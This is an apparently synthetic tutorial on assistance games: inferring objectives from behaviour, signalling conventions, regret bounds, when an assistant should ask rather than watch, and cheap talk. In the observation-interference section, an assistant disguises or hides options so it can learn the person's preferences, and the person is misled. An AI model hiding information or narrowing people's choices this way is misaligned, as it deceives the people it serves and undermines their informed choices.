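It helps to first work out what the assistant would do under each reading. In the office-supplies game, and in the block game with a prior above 1/3, both readings lead to the same response, so the designer doesn't need to choose. Where the responses differ, the designer has to estimate how many people teach. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that this kind of demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the person means to convey something. People in the experiments had that understanding because the researchers told them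 that someone was learning. Someone whose clicks a program records in the background probably doesn't have it, and data from before the assistant existed can't contain teaching aimed at the assistant.

An assistant can also allow for both possibilities. If it thinks that a share q of people teach, then on seeing a block at the side its belief in the low shape should be

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − q)/2)

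With a prior of 0.25 and q at 0.7, this is 0.69. The assistant builds the low shape, as a full teaching reader would, but remains open to correction. In principle, this is better than committing to either reading. But when Milli and Dragan gave their teaching reader a similar mixture, it fitted people's behaviour much better but inferred their rewards no more accurately. The literal reading, with some allowance for mistakes, is the safer default unless there is good evidence that people are teaching.

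That evidence should come from cases where the true objective eventually became known, and it should measure how often each reading identified the objective. How well a reading predicts people's actions is a poor substitute, because a model can score well just by predicting which actions are common overall, and that doesn't help distinguish one objective from another. Milli and Dragan construct nine observations in which one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, yet assigns the true objectives a lower probability than the other does.

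If an assistant assumes people are teaching when they aren't, it will become confident too soon. People will often undo what it does, and it will be wrong much more often than its stated confidence allows. In the block game, a designer could check whether people were teaching by looking at those who turned out to want the tall shape. If about half of them had put their block at the side, they were acting as if alone.

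An assistant that reads teachers literally makes mistakes that are harder to notice. People take detours, pause or repeat themselves for no reason connected with the task, and the assistant hardly changes its belief about what they want. Those with common objectives may not notice a problem, because the assistant would have guessed right anyway. The people to check on are those who want something unusual. If they keep getting the common result however they act, the assistant has probably learned all it can by reading actions literally.

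## Agree on what actions mean through repeated play

The players in the two-method game can't work out a code just by reasoning about each other. The students in the matching experiment agreed on a code by chatting, but players who can't talk have to build one from experience. Whether they succeed depends on how many objectives there are, how common each one is, and how each player learns.

### Lewis's signalling game

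The philosopher David Lewis devised a game to explain how signals could acquire meaning without anyone stating it. In an office version, a person wants each folder turned into either a report or slides, equally often, and puts a red or blue sticker on it. The assistant sees only the sticker and makes either a report or slides. Both players score 1 if the assistant makes what the person wanted and 0 otherwise. The choice of sticker doesn't itself affect the score, and the colors have no meaning at first. Two codes work every time: red for reports and blue for slides, or the reverse.

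Suppose each player gradually does more of whatever has worked better. By chance, the person has put red stickers on 52 per cent of the folders meant for reports and 48 per cent of those meant for slides, and blue stickers on the rest. The assistant then does slightly better by making reports from red folders and slides from blue ones, so it starts to do that more often. This gives the person a reason to use red more often for reports, which gives the assistant more reason to continue, until red always means reports and blue always means slides. If red had happened to be slightly more common on the slides folders, they would have ended up with the opposite code. They have no reason to favour either code only when the two are exactly balanced, and chance soon upsets that balance.

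This works because the stickers don't lower the payoff. In the two-method game, the slower method lowers the payoff by 1, so it benefits the person only if it raises the chance of the right follow-up by more than 1/ζ, or 10 percentage points when ζ is 10. Smaller accidental differences disappear, and the players keep using the faster method for everything.

When one task is much more common than the other, the players may never agree on what the signals mean, even when signalling takes no effort. Suppose nine folders in ten are for reports. With the same 52 to 48 lean, only about 11 per cent of blue folders are for slides, so the assistant does best to make a report every time. The stickers then no longer affect the result, and the person has no reason to use them consistently. The players may stay in this pattern, which gives the right result 90 per cent of the time. The assistant would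 gain by making slides from blue folders only if the person were more than nine times as likely to put a blue sticker on a folder for slides as on one for reports.

The person can avoid this by choosing a code at the start and keeping to it. If every blue folder is for slides, the assistant will learn this by occasionally trying slides, even if blue folders are rare.

The players can also get stuck when there is a third objective. If we add posters and a green sticker, with all three objectives equally likely, the players may end up using red for both reports and slides, and either blue or green for posters. The assistant then has to guess between reports and slides when it sees red, so the players are right two thirds of the time overall.

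The players use green as a second signal for posters. They could do better by using it for slides, but neither can start the change alone. If the person puts green on a folder for slides, they get a poster. If the assistant makes slides from a green folder, it is nearly always wrong, because green nearly always means a poster. The code can change if the person happens to stop using green for posters for a while, but the players' payoffs don't encourage that. As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out, theoretical work on such games doesn't guarantee that learners reach the best code, and usually doesn't establish how fast they learn.

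### Which equilibria learning programs reach

Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, ran four learning programs on a range of small signalling games. Three calculate which change in each player's probabilities would raise that player's expected payoff, and take a step in that direction. One of these, the optimistic method, then takes an extra step, as though the next round will be like the last. The fourth program, PPO, learns from sampled plays. The table shows how many of 50 runs from random starting points ended at the listed kind of equilibrium.

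| Equilibria in the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating, with different codes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One separating, one pooling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| Only partial pooling, two types of sender | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
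| Only partial pooling, four types of sender | 0% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

In the game with two codes, the sender earns 4 under one and 2 under the other, while the receiver earns 1 under either. Every run settled on one of the codes, depending on its starting point. Given these payoffs, a sender will move towards the code that earns it 4 if the receiver starts undecided. It will move towards the other code only if the receiver already tends to read the signals that way.

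The third row shows why stable behaviour shouldn't be treated as evidence of understanding. These programs can settle on either a pooling equilibrium or a separating one. Sahitaj and colleagues prove that, if every signal is in use, an equilibrium has a certain kind of local stability exactly when it is strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing any part of their strategy. Two standard families of learning methods return to such an equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

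How close the players must be to a code to be sure of returning to it depends partly on how likely the rarest objective is. In the sticker game, when the two objectives are equally likely, the formula guarantees a return if the players' error rates, summed over both objectives and both stickers, total less than about 6 percentage points. When one objective is nine times as likely as the other, the limit is about 1 point. These limits are very cautious, since nearly any starting point leads to a code when the objectives are equally likely.

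In the partial-pooling games, which are about reputation, the players' interests conflict. One type of sender has to imitate another just often enough to keep the receiver unsure how to respond. Three of the programs never settled into this pattern and mostly kept changing their strategies. The optimistic method always settled into it with two types of sender, but with four types it sometimes needed thousands of steps. Sahitaj and colleagues didn't test a game with a shared payoff and three or more objectives, so their results don't show how often these programs would get stuck using blue and green as synonyms.

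### When a coarser code is better

Pooling isn't always a failure to learn, since a coarse code takes fewer examples to pick up and might serve the players better at first. In *Frequentist Persuasion*, Sood and Best (2025) consider a receiver who doesn't know the sender's code and has to infer it from a record of past signals and the state behind each. If a signal isn't in the record, the receiver takes a default action. They argue that a sender may then withhold information even from a receiver with identical preferences.

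Their main example doesn't support this. It has four equally likely states and a record of four past cases. An action tailored to the true state pays 1, and one tailored to any other state pays −1. The default action pays 0.99 in three states and −2 in the fourth. Sood and Best report that giving each state its own signal is worth about −0.09, while sending the same signal every time is worth 0.11. But by their own payoffs, separate signals are worth much more. The chance that the current signal is in the record is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 0.68, and the receiver then earns 1. Otherwise the default earns 0.2425 on average. The total is

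0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.2425 ≈ 0.76

so the sender should reveal everything. The proof of their more general claim also has a flaw, because it allows the sender to change how often each state occurs, which their model rules out.

The idea does work in other games. Suppose a person wants reports, slides, large posters and small posters equally often. The right job is worth 1, a poster of the wrong size is worth 0.9, and any other mistake is worth 0. The assistant can also leave a folder for the person to deal with, which is always worth 0.5. It does this when it sees an unfamiliar sticker. The person can give each job its own sticker or use one sticker for both sizes of poster.

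| Past examples | Four stickers | Posters share a sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| 16 | 0.995 | 0.972 |

The shared sticker comes up twice as often, so the assistant is likely to see an example of it sooner. Sharing is better with up to seven examples, and after that the assistant has seen enough for the finer code to work better. This agrees with another result of Sood and Best, that as the record grows, the best signals approach those for a receiver who knows the code. So a person who uses one signal for two objectives with a new assistant may have good reason to separate them later.

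### Learning when the objective keeps changing

The objective may also change from round to round, as in the online assistance game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues. In each of T rounds, the players receive a payoff between 0 and 1, and the assistant sees only the payoff from its own response. The person, who knows θ, can also tell what the payoff from any other response would have been.

The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which compares the players' total payoff with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

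α × max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ)

Here r is the payoff, πᴴ is the person's map from objectives to actions, and πᴬ is the assistant's map from those actions to responses. The maximum is over all pairs of maps, while the second sum uses the maps the players actually followed. The number α is the fraction of the best total they have to match. If the best pair would have earned 900 and the players earned 800, their regret is 100 when α is 1. When α is 0.8, their regret is −80, so they did better than required.

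Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give learning algorithms for both players that make the average regret per round shrink towards zero, or below it, for α = 1 − 1/e, which is about 0.632. In the long run, the players therefore earn at least 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned. In the sticker game with two equally likely objectives, they must communicate to reach this level, since ignoring the stickers earns only 50 per cent. But the guarantee doesn't rule out the synonym trap, where they earn 67 per cent, or ignoring the person's choice of method in the two-method game at ζ = 10, which earns 9 out of a possible 13.5, also 67 per cent. In practice, the algorithms may do better than the theorem guarantees.

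### A steady person and a quick assistant

The person's algorithm begins with an imaginary planner who controls both players. Before each round, the planner uses the objectives so far to choose a policy for each player. The person follows their policy, and the assistant has to discover its own by trial and error. The assistant runs a separate copy of a standard learning method for each action the person can take, to learn which response works best after that action.

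The players' regret is then at most the planner's own regret, plus the assistant's loss while it adapts, plus a small term for the chance that the planner changes policy unusually often. Each time the person changes policy, some of what the assistant has learned about the meaning of their actions becomes wrong. The person should therefore change policy rarely, even if a slightly better one is available. The assistant should adapt quickly by discarding old lessons when they stop working. A method that weighs all past rounds equally would respond to a change too slowly.

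Ignoring constants and logarithms, the planner can keep its own regret over T rounds to about √T while changing policy about √T times. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 changes, or one every 100 rounds. The assistant loses about √100 = 10 learning a fixed policy over 100 rounds, so it loses about 1,000 over 100 changes. In general, the assistant loses about T^(1/4) in each of √T stretches of √T rounds, or about T^(3/4) in total.

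The players can reduce this to √T if they agree beforehand on how to announce changes. They share a random sequence of actions that means "new policy coming", and a list that assigns a sequence of actions to each of the assistant's possible policies. When the planner changes policy, the person plays the announcement and then the sequence for the new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to learn it by trial and error. With two actions, two responses and 10,000 rounds, the announcement takes 27 rounds and the policy another 2. The announcement is long so that it's very unlikely to occur by accident. During all 29 rounds, the person's actions have nothing to do with what they want.

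| Rounds | Average shortfall at rate T^(3/4) | Average shortfall at rate √T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Even if the person has only one possible action, the assistant has to find out which response is right more often, which takes many trials when two responses are almost equally good. No one knows whether players can reach √T without agreeing on a code first.

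The table shows how the shortfall shrinks, but the actual bounds are much larger. The players can lose at most 1 per round, so a bound is useful only once it falls below 1. With two actions and two responses, if we include the logarithms and take the hidden constants as 1, that takes about 25 million rounds for the slower bound and half a million for the faster one. These are worst-case bounds, and real learners may be much quicker, but we can learn little from the theorem about an assistant that someone uses a few hundred times.

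### Why the guarantee stops at 63 per cent

The limit exists because a good code is hard to find, and it would apply even if one program controlled both players. Suppose a person wants each of six kinds of document equally often but has only two stickers, and the assistant has three templates.

| Template | Kinds of document it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 4, 5, 6 |

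The best code uses one sticker for B and the other for C, which covers all six kinds. If we chose the most versatile template first, we would start with A and could then cover at most five kinds.

In general, a person with k stickers needs to find the k templates that together suit the most objectives, which computer scientists call the maximum coverage problem. Any choice of k templates gives an equally good code, because the person can assign one sticker to each template and use the sticker for a suitable one. Any code also gives a choice of templates that is at least as good as the code.

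If we add one template at a time, always choosing the one that helps most, each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of that total. This bound is 25 per cent for two stickers (k = 2) and rises towards 1/e, about 37 per cent, as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues get the same factor, but they need a more elaborate method because the objectives arrive one by one.

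Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that doing better is hard. Even telling apart problems where some k templates suit everyone from those where no k templates suit much more than 63 per cent is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would give fast solutions to every problem whose answers are easy to check. If an efficient pair of learners had a better guarantee, we could tell these problems apart by running the learners on randomly drawn objectives and checking whether any of their policies suited clearly more than 63 per cent. A yes from this test would always be correct, and whenever yes was the right answer, the test would have a fair chance of giving it. Such learners can therefore exist only if RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised tests of this kind exist for all those problems, which few computer scientists expect.

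This limit doesn't apply to small games, because the planner can check every policy. The assistant has four possible policies in a game with two actions and two responses, but ten billion in a game with ten of each.

### Objectives that respond to play

All these guarantees require the sequence of objectives to be fixed in advance. Suppose instead that an opponent chooses each objective after seeing the earlier rounds. There are three objectives and two signals, and the players earn 1 when the assistant names the objective correctly.

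With hindsight, some fixed code would have been right at least two thirds of the time, because the players could have left out whichever objective came up least. During play, though, there is always at least one objective that they have no better than an even chance of communicating. To do better than even on an objective, they need a signal that the assistant reads as that objective more than half the time. Each signal can play that part for only one objective, so two signals can't do it for all three. The opponent chooses the objective left over, and the players earn at most 1/2 a round on average. Their regret with α = 1 is therefore at least

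(2/3 − 1/2) × T = T/6

or 100 over 600 rounds. This loss grows in proportion to T, so practice never reduces the average. With N objectives and N − 1 signals, it is at least T(N − 2)/(2N), which approaches half a point per round as N grows.

The contrast with the earlier guarantee is smaller than it looks, because that guarantee requires only 63 per cent of the best total. With three objectives, this is 0.42 a round, which the bound doesn't rule out. With five objectives and four signals, it is just over 0.5, so even the weaker guarantee fails.

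Few people choose their objectives to defeat an assistant, but someone who does the easy jobs themselves and gives the assistant the ones it currently handles worst might have a similar effect.

### What this asks of a real person

The assistant needs to know only which responses it can give and what each one earned, and it can use any method that adapts to changes at the best possible rate. In practice, the person would have to rate every response, or the assistant would need some other reliable sign of how well it had done.

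The person's part is much harder. They have to remember every past objective, work out a plan for both players, and follow it even when the assistant keeps misunderstanding them. The plan depends only on the person's objectives, so they can't change their behaviour when the assistant seems to have learned a different code. Nobody does this unaided, and the theorem doesn't cover people who adjust to the assistant. The general advice that people should keep their habits steady and use an assistant that quickly detects changes in them still seems sound.

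A program could run the algorithm for the person, but the person would have to tell it their objective every round. Someone who can do that could usually tell the assistant instead.

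## Decide when to ask instead of watch

In the two-method game, the assistant could ask which follow-up the person wants. Suppose the person answers truthfully, and a question takes time and attention worth c whatever the answer. The person can then use the faster method and still get the right follow-up. With two equally likely objectives, the plans compare as follows.

| What the players do | Average payoff |
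|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 4 + ζ/2 |
| Reveal the objective through the choice of method | 3.5 + ζ |
| Ask | 4 + ζ − c |

The assistant should ask when c is below both ζ/2 and 0.5. The first limit ensures that asking is better than revealing nothing, and the second that it is better than revealing the objective by acting. If ζ is 0.6, for example, c must be below 0.3. Once ζ passes 1, the limit stays at 0.5 because the person could always reveal the objective by acting, which is slower, instead of answering.

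That last limit assumes that the players share a code. If they don't, the person's choice of method reveals nothing, and only the ζ/2 limit applies. At ζ = 10, a question is then worth up to 5, ten times as much as it is to players with a code. A new assistant should therefore ask more questions than one that has had time to develop a code with the person.

If θ is fixed for T rounds, one answer at the start serves all of them, so the limit of ζ/2 becomes Tζ/2. The limit of 0.5 doesn't change, because one use of the slower method would also serve for the whole game. Over ten rounds, a follow-up worth only 0.1 justifies a question that reduces the payoff by nearly 0.5. But if the person's ordinary work will reveal the objective after k rounds, the answer helps only until then, so k replaces T.

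An assistant that is already fairly sure of the answer should ask less. If it gives one objective a probability p of at least 1/2, a single-round question prevents a mistake only 1 − p of the time, and the limits of ζ/2 and 0.5 fall to (1 − p)ζ and 1 − p. When p is 0.9, they are 0.1ζ and 0.1. An assistant that asks for confirmation whenever it is not certain will often waste more of the person's time than its mistakes would.

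### Where watching falls short

The case for asking is much stronger when an objective is hard to show by acting. With eight equally likely objectives, the person using the short code we looked at earlier loses 1.5 on methods, and the assistant gets 1.25 follow-ups wrong before it is certain. If ζ is 1 and the game is long, one open question that immediately identified the objective would be worth up to 2.75. A person may also have enough actions to choose from, but find that the revealing one requires too great a sacrifice. A patient can tell a care robot about a nut allergy in a few words, but could demonstrate it only by eating nuts.

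Frequent changes in the objective are also a reason to talk, though not necessarily to ask questions. Suppose the objective carries over to the next round nine times in ten, and the players lose 0.2 whenever they talk. If the assistant asks every round, they lose 0.2 a round. If the person instead signals a change by using the slower method, they lose 0.1 a round on average. If the assistant asks the person to speak up when something changes, and takes silence to mean that nothing has, they lose an average of 0.02.

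When the first action can't be undone, the assistant has no early rounds to learn from. A 5 per cent chance of buying the wrong non-refundable ticket for £400 is an expected loss of £20, so almost any question is worth asking. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) gives an extreme example with several people. Villagers each decide whether to join a hunt that succeeds, and is worth 1 to everyone, only if all of them join. Each villager privately knows how much of a burden joining would be, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to slightly more than 1 on the same scale. Without talk, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts, because each villager fears that someone else will stay at home. If they first say yes or no, everyone whose burden is at most 1 can say yes, and they hunt if all of them do. With ten villagers and burdens of up to 1.01, the hunt goes ahead about nine times in ten.

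Finally, some situations never come up while the assistant is watching. A traveller on a route without flights can't show through their choices how they feel about planes, but they can tell the assistant if it asks. The assistant should treat such answers with more caution than others, since the person may never have faced the choice either.

### Answers when both want the same thing

Game theorists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send, bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs. A person's answer to a question is comparable even though answering takes time, because they spend that time whatever they say. How far the assistant can trust the answer depends on whether the person has a reason to say something false.

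*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with Sally and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco thinks both are equally likely and can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. The first number in each pair is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

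If Rayco believes what Sally says, she does best to tell the truth, because a mistake by Rayco would hurt her too, so truthful answers are an equilibrium. Babbling is another equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores Sally and always offers her the undemanding job, so she has no reason to say anything informative. Sally could also say "swordfish" when her ability is high and "sauerkraut" when it is low, and this would be an equilibrium too if Rayco understood what the words meant.

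In theory, babbling is as stable with words as it was in the two-method game, but Farrell and Rabin argue that it matters much less. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to mislead them. Methods a and a′ have no such shared meaning, which probably explains why the students in the matching experiment did so much better when they could chat.

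If Sally instead wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Farrell and Rabin call a type self-signalling if the speaker wants to be taken for that type exactly when she is that type. A designer can apply the same test to a question by checking, for each objective, whether a person with a different objective would like the assistant to think they had this one. If so, the person's answer alone is weak evidence that they have it.

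People may also prefer not to answer. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco, it will hire her to do that task, a job worth 2 to her. If she doesn't, it will hire her as a manager and let her choose the task, a job worth 3. There is an equilibrium in which she tells Rayco, but only because Rayco interprets any refusal as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd, and it would be equally odd for an assistant to treat "I'd rather not say" as choosing one of its options.

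### When the person wants a little more

Some people fall between these cases because they would like to exaggerate, but only to a limited degree. Suppose a company's booking assistant chooses how comfortable an employee's trip should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trip calls for a level θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale and which only the employee knows. The assistant aims to book exactly θ, while the employee wants θ + b, where b is a small bias that both know about. Each loses the squared distance between their target and the level booked.

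The employee can't simply report θ. If the assistant believed the report, the employee would add b, and if the assistant subtracted b, the employee would add 2b. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise answers. If the assistant recognises only a few answers, the next one up may exaggerate more than the employee wants.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of such a game works like this, with the scale divided into intervals and the employee in effect naming one. We can find the intervals from the employee at a boundary, who must be indifferent between the answers on either side. On hearing an answer, the assistant books the midpoint of that interval. For an employee at the boundary θₙ, the level they want, θₙ + b, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints, which gives

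θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N of them and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

When b is 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the employee can give at most three different answers. The first interval has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the other two are 0.2 and 0.4 longer than the first.

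| Answer | The trip calls for | The assistant books |
|---|---|---|
| "Basic" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Standard" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| "Comfortable" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

An employee at 0.133 wants 0.183, which is 0.117 from both of the first two bookings. The answers become vaguer in the direction people exaggerate, and the top one covers more than half the scale. An assistant that took "comfortable" to mean 0.9 would make the same kind of mistake as one that reads a pooled action as a clear one. If b reaches 1/4, only one answer is possible, and it conveys nothing.

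The assistant can do much better by letting the employee choose. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of the same MIT course, gives the best rule of this kind: the employee may pick any level up to 1 − b, here 0.95. With b at 1/20, the average losses are:

| | Assistant's loss | Employee's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| One of three answers | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The employee picks, up to 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

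Both do better, but only if the assistant commits to the rule. An employee who picks 0.55 has revealed that the trip calls for 0.5. If the assistant then booked 0.5, employees would soon ask for more.

How a designer frames the question can matter as much as the size of the bias. Wolitzky notes that if θ comes in steps, a speaker can't exaggerate by just a little. With steps of a quarter, telling the truth is an equilibrium for any b up to 1/8. Asking for a comparison also works when ratings aren't credible. Suppose a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale, and the values of each good and of the buyer's alternative to buying are uniform between 0 and 1. The seller can't credibly praise both goods but can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In the office where everyone marked their requests as urgent, the assistant could ask each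 person which of their own requests should come first. Wolitzky warns that if the seller slightly prefers to sell one of the goods, that preference may decide the recommendation.

### Why a conversation can do more than one answer

*Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) showed that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has any information. The assistant has no information to contribute, but it can contribute randomness.

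Wolitzky works through an example by Krishna and Morgan, in which b is 1/10. A single answer can then only separate trips below 0.3 from those above it. A conversation can go further:

1. The employee says whether θ is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the assistant books 0.1 and they stop.
2. If it is above, they hold a lottery that allows them to continue with probability 5/9.
3. If they continue, the employee says whether θ is below or above 0.4, and the assistant books 0.3 or 0.7. If not, it books 0.6.

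The employee at 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "below" gets 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" gets exactly 0.3 if the conversation continues, but 0.6 if it stops, a loss of 0.09. With a 4/9 chance of stopping, the expected loss from saying "above" is also 0.04, so the risk of being left with a vague answer removes the employee's reason to exaggerate. If the conversation always continued, "above" would be the better answer and the first step would fail.

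This works only if neither side can rig the lottery, because the assistant would always like to hear more, and so would an employee just above 0.2. They therefore use a jointly controlled lottery, like the one in Hart's equilibria but with nine equally likely results instead of two. Both name a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, add the two, and subtract 9 if the sum is 9 or more. They continue if the result is 4 or less. For example, if the employee says 7 and the assistant says 4, the result is 2 and they continue.

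The conversation reduces the assistant's average loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300, less than 3 per cent, which is too small a gain to justify building an assistant around it. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that more rounds help at higher biases in the same model. When b is between 1/8 and about 0.35, each extra round improves on the best conversation of the type the paper studies. A conversation can still convey some information when b is above 1/4, where a single message conveys none.

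Proof makes a larger difference. *Long Persuasion Games* (Forges and Koessler, 2006) describes a game in which an expert earns 0 however long the players talk, because the expert would always want to pass off one state as the other. If the expert can also show proof, one message can earn the expert 2 in either state, and a conversation can earn 3. In that conversation, the expert first gives a hint that is right three times in four. After one of the two possible hints, the players jointly toss a coin to decide whether the expert must show the proof. A person may likewise gain by showing an assistant a receipt or a diary entry, and by waiting until the conversation calls for it.

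A trusted go-between can sometimes achieve outcomes that conversation alone cannot, for instance by hearing the person's answer and passing on only a randomised recommendation. In *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, Vida and Forges (2011) prove that two players can do essentially as well without telling a go-between anything, if each first receives private random instructions on how to talk and the two sets are correlated.

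### Assistants that hide things in order to find out

An assistant that can't ask may be able to learn by changing the choice the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. It defines interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and on immediate payoffs.

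In one example, a person picks one of two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors from different makers. The person cares a little about the maker and a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics work. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and a graphics machine for them. It can make one of the current options look like a graphics machine and see which one the person picks.

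To compare the assistant's options, suppose the right maker is worth 1, the right type of machine is worth 10, and every preference is equally likely.

| The assistant | First job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the true options | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Disguises one option | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Shows the true options and asks | 1 | 10 | 11 − c |

If the assistant can't ask a question, the disguise is a much better plan for both the person and the assistant. When it can ask, the disguise is worse as long as c is below 0.5, the average amount the person loses by picking a maker blindly. This threshold is the same as in the two-method game because the disguise also gives up some of an action's value to get information.

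Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, every optimal pair of strategies requires either that the assistant interferes or that the person sometimes gives up immediate payoff to send a signal. The person could, for example, use the choice of maker as a code for the type of machine, but Emmons and colleagues think people are unlikely to do that. If both players can send messages freely, there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere and the person chooses what they like best.

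The assistant may also interfere to tell the person something. Suppose it knows which versions of a program will work on the person's computer, and the person sees only a list of the available versions. If it can't speak, it should remove the versions that won't work from the list, although this technically leaves the person with less information. It doesn't need to remove them if it can tell the person which ones work. An assistant with no private information never has to interfere with a person who responds optimally.

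These theorems assume that messages take no effort, are unlimited and are always understood. Emmons and colleagues note that in practice communication takes the person time and effort, the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other, and asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome. They avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs. But the person in the computer example takes the menu at face value and is misled. If they find out, the assistant can no longer assume that they choose sincerely from its menus.

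An assistant that can ask questions may still have reason to withhold information. In a third example, a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If the person makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes with β at 1, they earn about 3.86 on average after reading the manual and 3.93 after reading the summary, because they often pick the wrong setting when they know that little is at stake. The gain is tiny and depends on that model of error, but it suggests that an assistant's questions should leave out details that wouldn't change the answer.

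Emmons and colleagues also simulated a simple shopping game in which the assistant could hide some of five products before the person chose. They ran it 30,000 times for each setting. When the assistant knew nothing that the person didn't, each product it hid made the result worse. Hiding products became more useful as the assistant knew more. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five, effectively choosing for the person. The person was simulated too, so these results show which incentives arise in the model, not how people would respond.

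### How much has to be said

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long a conversation has to be for a person and an assistant to agree on the value of a task when each knows something different about it. They exchange messages until their estimates of the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The assistant needs less agreement than this if it only has to pick the right follow-up.

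A counting argument gives the lower bound. Suppose the value depends on a number that only the person knows. If the person sends t bits, there are at most 2ᵗ possible messages. After each message, the assistant's best estimate is close enough only for a range of numbers with width proportional to ε. Together, these ranges cover at most a constant times ε2ᵗ of the possible numbers, so t has to grow like log₂(1/ε). Each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about 3.3 more bits, or three to four yes-or-no answers.

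That takes little conversation, but M unrelated tasks need M times as much. Nayebi's formula also multiplies by N² for N participants, which looks too pessimistic, because in the example behind the proof they need to agree on a sum and could pass a running total round the group and then announce it. This problem doesn't arise with one person and one assistant.

These are worst cases, and a real person's objectives are usually related. Someone who hates early flights probably also hates early meetings, so one answer can inform many decisions. An assistant that knows how a person's preferences are related needs to ask far fewer questions than one that treats each task as new.

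Nayebi also gives an upper bound. With one task, two players can always reach agreement in a number of messages of order

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of states the task can be in. The D appears because the players may start with different priors and have to build a common one. If twenty yes-or-no features describe a task, D is over a million. This doesn't show that they need a million messages, since the lower bound is far smaller. Earlier work by Scott Aaronson found that players who begin with the same prior can agree in a number of messages that doesn't depend on D at all. The assistance game assumes a common prior, so it leaves out this part of the problem.

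*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives another lower bound, for a human and an AI system that differ in how finely they can distinguish situations. The more they differ in this way, the more they need to communicate. The result gives the form of this relationship but doesn't provide a figure for any actual pair.

### When the answer is wrong

So far we have assumed that the person knows what they want and can say it. If their answer is right only with probability r, asking in the two-method game earns 4 + rζ − c, and the limits on c become (r − 1/2)ζ and 0.5 − (1 − r)ζ.

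| ζ, with r = 0.9 | Asking beats revealing nothing if c is below | Asking beats revealing by acting if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |

As the stakes rise, an unreliable answer improves more on knowing nothing, but it also falls further short of a reliable action. If the follow-up is worth more than 5 and the players have a code, the person should show what they want through their actions, even if there is no penalty for asking.

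An answer may be wrong because the person has a reason to distort it. The booking example shows how to allow for this when the bias is known, but usually it isn't. But Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. They cite a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum for purely self-interested players, apparently because some told the truth when lying would have benefited them.

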